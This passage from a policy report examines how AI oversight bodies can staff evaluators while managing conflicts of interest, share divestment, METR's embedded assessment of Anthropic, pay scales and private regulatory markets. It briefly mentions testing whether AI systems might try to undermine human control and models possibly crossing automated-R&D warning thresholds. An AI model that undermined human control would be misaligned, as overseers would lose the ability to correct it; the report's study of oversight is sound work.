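The body doesn't have to lose this time, since she can do more work on the other developers while colleagues cover for her. Rare skills are harder to cover. Suppose a body has two biology specialists, each recused from one of the five developers at random. There is a 20% chance that both are recused from the same developer, leaving nobody to run the biology tests on its models. If the body has only one specialist, there will always be one developer whose models nobody can test.

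A director's conflicts are even harder to contain. She could let a deputy sign the report on her former employer, as Mary Jo White recused herself from dozens of SEC investigations. But deciding which dangers to test for affects all five companies, and she can't recuse herself from that without giving up much of her job.

A one-year recusal may also be too short. Research found that SEC staff who review companies' accounts were less likely to flag errors when they had certain ties from earlier jobs, and McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* suggests a cooling-off period for newly hired regulators. These loyalties weakened only after several years, according to the school's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* An evaluator on a two-year contract might therefore have to be recused from work on her former employer for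 the whole contract, though she would probably be the person who knew its models best.

### Selling the shares

Recusal works especially badly for an evaluator who owns shares in a developer. She gains when that developer's model passes, but she may also gain when a competitor's model fails, and recusal from the first developer's tests doesn't remove that second conflict. If a competitor's bad result would clearly raise the value of her shares, section 208 might bar her from that test too. In the worst case, owning shares in one developer could prevent her from testing models from any of the five.

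US rules allow small holdings. The Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002) raised the limit for most specific cases from $5,000 to $15,000. The exemption covers only publicly traded shares, so a researcher with a few thousand dollars of stock in a private developer can't use it. EU officials may not keep a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake could impair their independence.

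Selling shares to comply with a divestment rule can be difficult because private companies often restrict who may buy their shares and when. An employee who does find a buyer may owe a lot of tax on the gain in the year she joins the government. She also usually loses any shares she hasn't yet earned when she leaves the company.

In the United States, officials who have to sell assets can defer tax on the gain under *26 U.S.C. § 1043*. Before selling, the official asks the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which confirms that the sale is needed to avoid a conflict. After the sale, she has 60 days to put the proceeds into US government bonds or approved diversified funds. She pays tax now only on any part of the gain that she doesn't reinvest, and the rest becomes taxable when she sells the new investments.

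Suppose an evaluator's shares cost her $100,000 and are now worth $2 million. At the top federal rate of 20% on long-term gains, she could owe up to $380,000 when she sells. If she reinvests all the proceeds, she owes nothing yet. If she reinvests $1.5 million, she owes tax on the other $500,000, up to $100,000.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), one purpose of the deferral is to help the government attract qualified people. The deferral covers ordinary employees, which should include evaluators on term appointments, but not "special government employees", who work for only part of the year. An outside expert whom an AI body calls in for a few weeks would therefore have to sell assets without the deferral.

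For someone leaving a fast-growing AI company, however, the tax is a smaller cost than the lost growth in her shares. Investing the deferred $380,000 at 5% a year for three years earns the evaluator about $60,000. If the shares she sold triple in that time while her new investments grow by 5% a year, she ends up about $3.7 million worse off than if she had kept them. The shares could also collapse, but someone who expected that would have sold them anyway.

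### How Ian Hogarth gave up his AI investments

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British taskforce that grew into AISI in June 2023. He owned shares in four companies in its field: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He agreed with DSIT's top civil servant not to hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work, and DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records how he carried this out.

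He gave up his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which the department considered outside the taskforce's scope. The price was set at the value on the date he became chair, so that he could not profit from any rise before the sale, including one his own decisions had helped to cause. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.

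The fixed price works well for shares that take months to sell, because it ends the official's financial stake on her first day. It also increases her sacrifice, because she gives up any later rise in the shares' value. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and $183 billion in September 2025. Even after dilution from new share issues, an early stake would have grown many times over.

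Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to stand aside from procurement involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass on confidential information. These promises are harder for outsiders to check than a sale of his stakes would be, because they can't see what he tells his colleagues.

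Hogarth's case is an imperfect model for ordinary evaluators because he had a successful career and other investments, while a young researcher's shares may be most of what she owns. She would give them up for a job at AISI that pays at most £145,000, and she couldn't get them back if the job ended early. Collin Burns, who had reportedly sold shares to become director of CAISI, lost the post within days.

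## Which staffing designs suit frontier AI, given how it differs from banking and drugs?

Most studies of SEC lawyers, bank supervisors and patent examiners measured how the prospect of a future job influenced them. They provide little evidence about conflicts like Ian Hogarth's, which came from shares he already owned. Frontier AI also differs from finance and drugs in other ways, and some older findings apply to it better than others.

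| | Finance and drugs | Frontier AI | Effect on the earlier findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of employers** | Thousands of financial firms and many drug companies | A handful of developers | Strengthens the evidence on favouritism |
| **Pay gap** | Modest for patent examiners, large for SEC lawyers | Often several times a public salary | Strengthens whichever incentive already exists |
| **Ageing of skill** | Slow enough for long careers | Fast, and probably getting faster | Weakens the case for a closed service |
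| **Shareholdings** | Mostly listed shares, which are easy to sell | Often large stakes in private companies | Weakens the reassuring results on recruits from industry |
| **Power to demand information** | Strong | Strong only in the EU | Weakens the evidence on leniency and makes information dependence more important |
| **Records of decisions** | Court dockets, exam results, patent files | Few, and many are secret | Leaves researchers unable to check the other five |

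A bank examiner who offends one bank can still apply to hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator who offends one of five developers loses a fifth of the possible employers in her field. Competition between developers offsets this a little, since one might want to hire whoever found the flaws in a rival's model. But competition gives her no reason to be strict on questions where all five want the same answer, such as whether a category of test is necessary.

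The pay gap makes this worse. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel estimated that a suitable lead scientific adviser for the office could earn six or seven figures at a leading AI company. Patent examiners stood to gain far less, yet their favouritism more than doubled in years when private employers were hiring heavily.

The speed of change weakens the case for a closed service more than anything else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate. If half of an evaluator's frontier skill used to become outdated in a year without practice, and skill now ages twice as fast, only a quarter would still be current after a year. Testing skill may not age in step with model progress, though, because knowing how to design a fair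 experiment stays useful longer than knowing how to get the best out of one model.

A regulator who used to be an AI researcher and kept her shares may well get richer when her old employer's model passes. DeHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had come from law firms were neither softer nor tougher than their colleagues, but that finding may not apply here, because those lawyers had no similar financial stake in whether their old firms' clients escaped penalties.

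Legal power affects two of the older findings in opposite directions. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the company supplies its data. In AI, only the EU AI Office has comparable powers. Its access to a model may include source code, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

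AISI and CAISI have to ask companies for information, so even their most honest evaluators may not find out what they need to know. But their staff also have less to offer a company in return for a job. Brezis and Weiss argue that a company will hire a regulator in return for leniency only if the leniency is worth more to it than the wage, and a favorable report is worth less when it comes from a body that can't block a release. The evidence on rent-seeking therefore applies best to the AI Office, and would apply more to the other two if they gained similar powers.

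The EU's procedure may leave little record of its most important decisions. A developer can offer commitments during talks with the office, and the Commission can make these binding and declare that no further action is needed. Such deals resemble the early settlements that were missing from the study of SEC lawyers. An AI body could at least keep a confidential log of who worked on each evaluation, what they recommended and what their managers changed. In ten years, researchers could compare those recommendations with the jobs people took afterwards.

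### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a skilled evaluator can remain dependent on the company it assesses, even when that company cooperates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's effort to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

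METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. In the public part of the evidence, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

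Outsiders can't check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might speed up its rivals, which is a reasonable motive. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust the one METR chose.

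METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models, and METR used most of them to analyse data. An evaluator that relies on a company's models for its analysis has another reason to preserve its relationship with that company.

This dependence did not make METR agree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a staff survey. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

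Bank examiners also keep most of their evidence confidential, but they work for an agency that can act on it, whereas METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a call for Congress to subpoena the company and read the full version. A simpler option would be a standing rule requiring developers to let outside evaluators send their unredacted evidence to a public body that can use it and must protect trade secrets.

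Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff feel able to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. All three dispute OpenAI's account, while the company says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, employees may be more careful the next time METR asks to interview them.

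### Evaluators who share the safety community's outlook

Outside AI developers, many of the people who can test for loss of control belong to a fairly small community of researchers and donors who consider it a serious danger. METR gives that danger as the reason for its work. This could lead evaluators to go easy on developers whose staff are their friends, or to accept alarming evidence too readily.

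METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR grew. It later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof. The social ties are better documented, and are the kind that Kwak describes in his account of cultural capture. They give METR's staff reasons to think well of Anthropic's staff, but they are not evidence that any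 finding changed as a result.

The second bias could arise without any such ties. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe fund people who look for signs of one, and a researcher who decides the risk is small has less reason to stay in the field. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the government experts who accept low pay to stay are likewise the ones with strong views.

METR can partly answer both charges. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, and its policy is to disclose conflicts that it can't remove. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is some evidence that METR didn't settle on its conclusion in advance, but an evaluator inclined to worry could still have given alarming data too much weight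 once it saw them.

Such leanings have more room to influence judgments about AI because the science is less settled. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that companies don't make standard safety claims that outsiders could check. An AI evaluator therefore has to decide for herself what would count as evidence, without the decades of agreed practice that restrain an FDA statistician's opinions.

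One group's outlook could also spread to several governments. METR receives money from AISI, gives the EU AI Office technical help on loss-of-control risks and belongs to a consortium set up by NIST. If all three bodies rely on the same few people's view of the risks, they may miss the same problems. A public body could guard against this by hiring some testers from auditing, statistics and cybersecurity, and by asking someone sceptical of a particular risk to help design a test that would change her mind.

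### Researchers leaving the developers

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, according to Digital Market Reports. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow.

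People who leave for these reasons have up-to-date skills and probably little wish to go back, so the hope of a future job should influence them less than it would other recruits. But they may hold a grievance. A developer could fairly object if someone it had fired, or who had resigned in protest, led the tests of its next model. That person could start by testing other developers' models, as recusal rules would normally require.

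Governments were badly placed to hire these people. CAISI listed no openings that autumn, and the AI Office's next posts start in 2027. AISI was recruiting, but a nonprofit can offer the same kind of work without security vetting. A few well-known resignations don't show how many people with testing skills are available.

### A permanent core with fixed-term specialists

In this design, permanent officials handle legal work, records and decisions, while specialists join for two to four years to build and run tests. The oversight body can then keep its institutional knowledge while regularly renewing its frontier skill.

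For this to work, the permanent officials and the specialists have to understand each other. At the New York Fed, managers softened examiners' findings in search of consensus, and permanent officials who can't follow a technical argument could soften a specialist's report in the same way. Some of the permanent posts should therefore go to engineers, who should have enough time to do testing that they stay competent. The body could also keep each specialist's original finding on file, along with written reasons from anyone who overruled it.

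A body that hires 30 specialists in its first year on three-year contracts could lose all 30 at once. If it staggered the contracts' end dates, it would lose about ten a year.

The design is cheap because it needs no new pay scale, but its results are largely unknown. The nearest proposal for the SEC recommended giving each director from industry a deputy promoted from the staff, but didn't test the idea.

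The AI Office already comes close to this mixture, though on a small scale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models just before its powers began, slightly fewer than the "over 40" Henna Virkkunen gave in a parliamentary reply. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

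The target is probably best measured from the 71 people in the office's two main oversight units. Suppose a sixth of the staff leave each year, as six-year contracts imply. To grow from 71 to 160 over four years, the office would have to hire 89 more people and replace about 77 who left, which means hiring about 42 a year. The Commission plans to add about 40 in 2027 and would have to repeat that every year until 2030. The target is also for total staff, so it doesn't specify how many of the 160 could test a model.

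### Special pay scales

Congress gave the federal banking agencies the power to set their own pay in 1989 and the SEC a similar power in 2002. A 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientific staff up to the president's salary of $400,000.

An AI body with the FDA's authority could do a lot for an individual evaluator. In the earlier example, conduct that raised her chance of a $600,000 job by ten percentage points was worth $42,000 a year. At a public salary of $400,000 instead of $180,000, it would be worth $20,000. But paying 50 evaluators the extra $220,000 would cost

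50 × $220,000 = $11 million

a year, which is more than CAISSI's whole budget. It would still be a small sum for a government, and less than many developers spend on a single training run.

High pay protects an official's independence best when she fears losing her job. She has little reason to fear that if a developer would hire her the next day for more money, and no government can match the shares a developer can offer. Special pay scales are therefore more likely to improve recruitment than to keep officials independent.

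The record is mixed even on staffing. Highly educated banking supervisors left about two years sooner than their colleagues, despite the agencies' higher pay. The FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, though the 2025 layoffs probably explain more of them than its pay does. Nobody can tell from either case how many more people would have left on ordinary salaries.

### Staff on loan

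American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, usually for two years and at most for four. An academic on loan has a job to return to that isn't at a company she has tested. Borrowing her is probably the easiest way to get an independent expert quickly, provided that her laboratory doesn't depend on a developer for grants or computing power. She is likely to have limited practical experience with the newest models, since most universities can't afford to train anything similar.

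An employee on loan from a developer has that experience but little independence, because her employer will decide her next promotion. She would also see rivals' unreleased models, and her employer would benefit from whatever she remembered. If the developer keeps paying her salary, the government gets free help from a company it is supposed to examine. She could still help build shared testing software, where other people can inspect every line she writes, but she shouldn't judge models.

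Loans in the opposite direction, from regulator to developer, look more promising. An evaluator who spends six months at a developer could update her skills and learn where a company might hide a bad result. Kwak's evidence on social ties suggests she would also make friends there, so on her return she should test other developers' models first. Any loyalty to the developer could last, since research on SEC staff who review company accounts found that their loyalties from earlier jobs faded only after several years. No study has yet compared borrowed AI evaluators with permanent ones.

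### Training and research in house

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission trains inspectors for more than a year on replica control rooms. An AI oversight body can't copy this directly, because a course that took a year to write would be out of date when it began. Methods are also unsettled, as Cotra points out, so much of what evaluators need to know isn't yet in any course and they have to learn it by doing research.

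*Reflections on AISI* explains that evaluators' work depends on whether developers agree on a danger and have built defences against it. Where they have, as with the misuse of models for biological weapons, evaluators can concentrate on breaking those defences. Loss of control is harder to evaluate because experts disagree about how plausible it is and what form it would take, so evaluators must first work out what to test. Irving thinks independent groups may find approaches that developers overlook.

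Research also helps with recruitment, since it gives talented people a reason to accept lower pay, and published results let outsiders judge their skill. But publications also help developers spot staff to hire away, and researchers who want to publish may spend less time on routine monitoring.

The main cost is computing power. A public body can't afford full-scale training runs, but it can buy its own access to models, so it wouldn't have to rely on free tokens as METR does. AISI has the best published record so far, but it built that record largely with people who already had the skills. It is still unknown whether a public body could train new graduates to become frontier evaluators.

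### Outside evaluators under public supervision

A government can also leave some testing to organisations that aren't bound by civil service pay scales. Anthropic has started to arrange something similar for itself. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It also said that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

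These are sensible conditions, but Anthropic chose the evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the plan to having supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges objects that Anthropic could end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors, and that METR has only about 35 staff to watch a company of thousands.

Public supervision could fix the first problem. The government would choose or approve the evaluators, guarantee their access, pay them from a levy on all developers and receive their full reports. The EU already has part of this, because the AI Office can appoint independent experts from its scientific panel to evaluate a model. But Christoph warns that very few people are qualified to do these evaluations. The same organisation may then both work inside a developer and advise its regulator, as METR now does with Anthropic and the AI Office.

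In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) go much further and propose an industry of licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and require companies to buy regulation from a licensed firm. These firms would compete to develop better testing methods, and the government would audit them and could withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies can't turn broad goals into technical rules fast enough, while leaving the rules to industry would hand public decisions to private companies. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying this service.

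Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system. A developer that submits to a government-approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing its models. If a developer captured such a body, the public would get a worthless certificate and also lose the right to sue. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer that disliked every available body could opt out.

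One objection to both plans is that private regulators can be captured too. A regulator that depends on fees from the companies it oversees has a reason to be lenient so that they choose it. Bond issuers generally pay the agencies that rate their debt, and rating analysts were lenient toward their future employers. The problem is worse in frontier AI, because a private regulator with five possible clients could hardly afford to lose one. A developer might also buy the regulator or hire its best testers.

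In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to examine how a government should pay private regulators. In their model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and AI companies see its decision before choosing how safe to be. Paying the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches can discourage good testing. If good testing scares companies into behaving safely, the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing to cover the cost of the tests, so it is better off testing badly.

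Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator every time, except when the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. A simplified version shows what this requires. Let g be the fee, k the extra cost of good testing and m the chance that the government discovers a miss. Assume that good testing makes companies behave and poor testing catches nothing. Good testing then pays better if

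g − k > (1 − m)g, which means g > k/m

The fee has to be larger when the government is less likely to discover misses. If good testing costs an extra $2 million and the government would discover half of all misses, the fee has to exceed $4 million. If it would discover only a tenth, the fee has to exceed $20 million.

Bova and colleagues also find that a regulatory market balances safety against excessive regulation better than direct regulation does when the risks are uncertain. But they simulate 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by copying whoever does well, and frontier AI has far fewer of both. They add that the government must keep its own strong capacity to monitor AI companies. To find what private regulators miss, the government would need some of the scarce testers it had hoped to do without.
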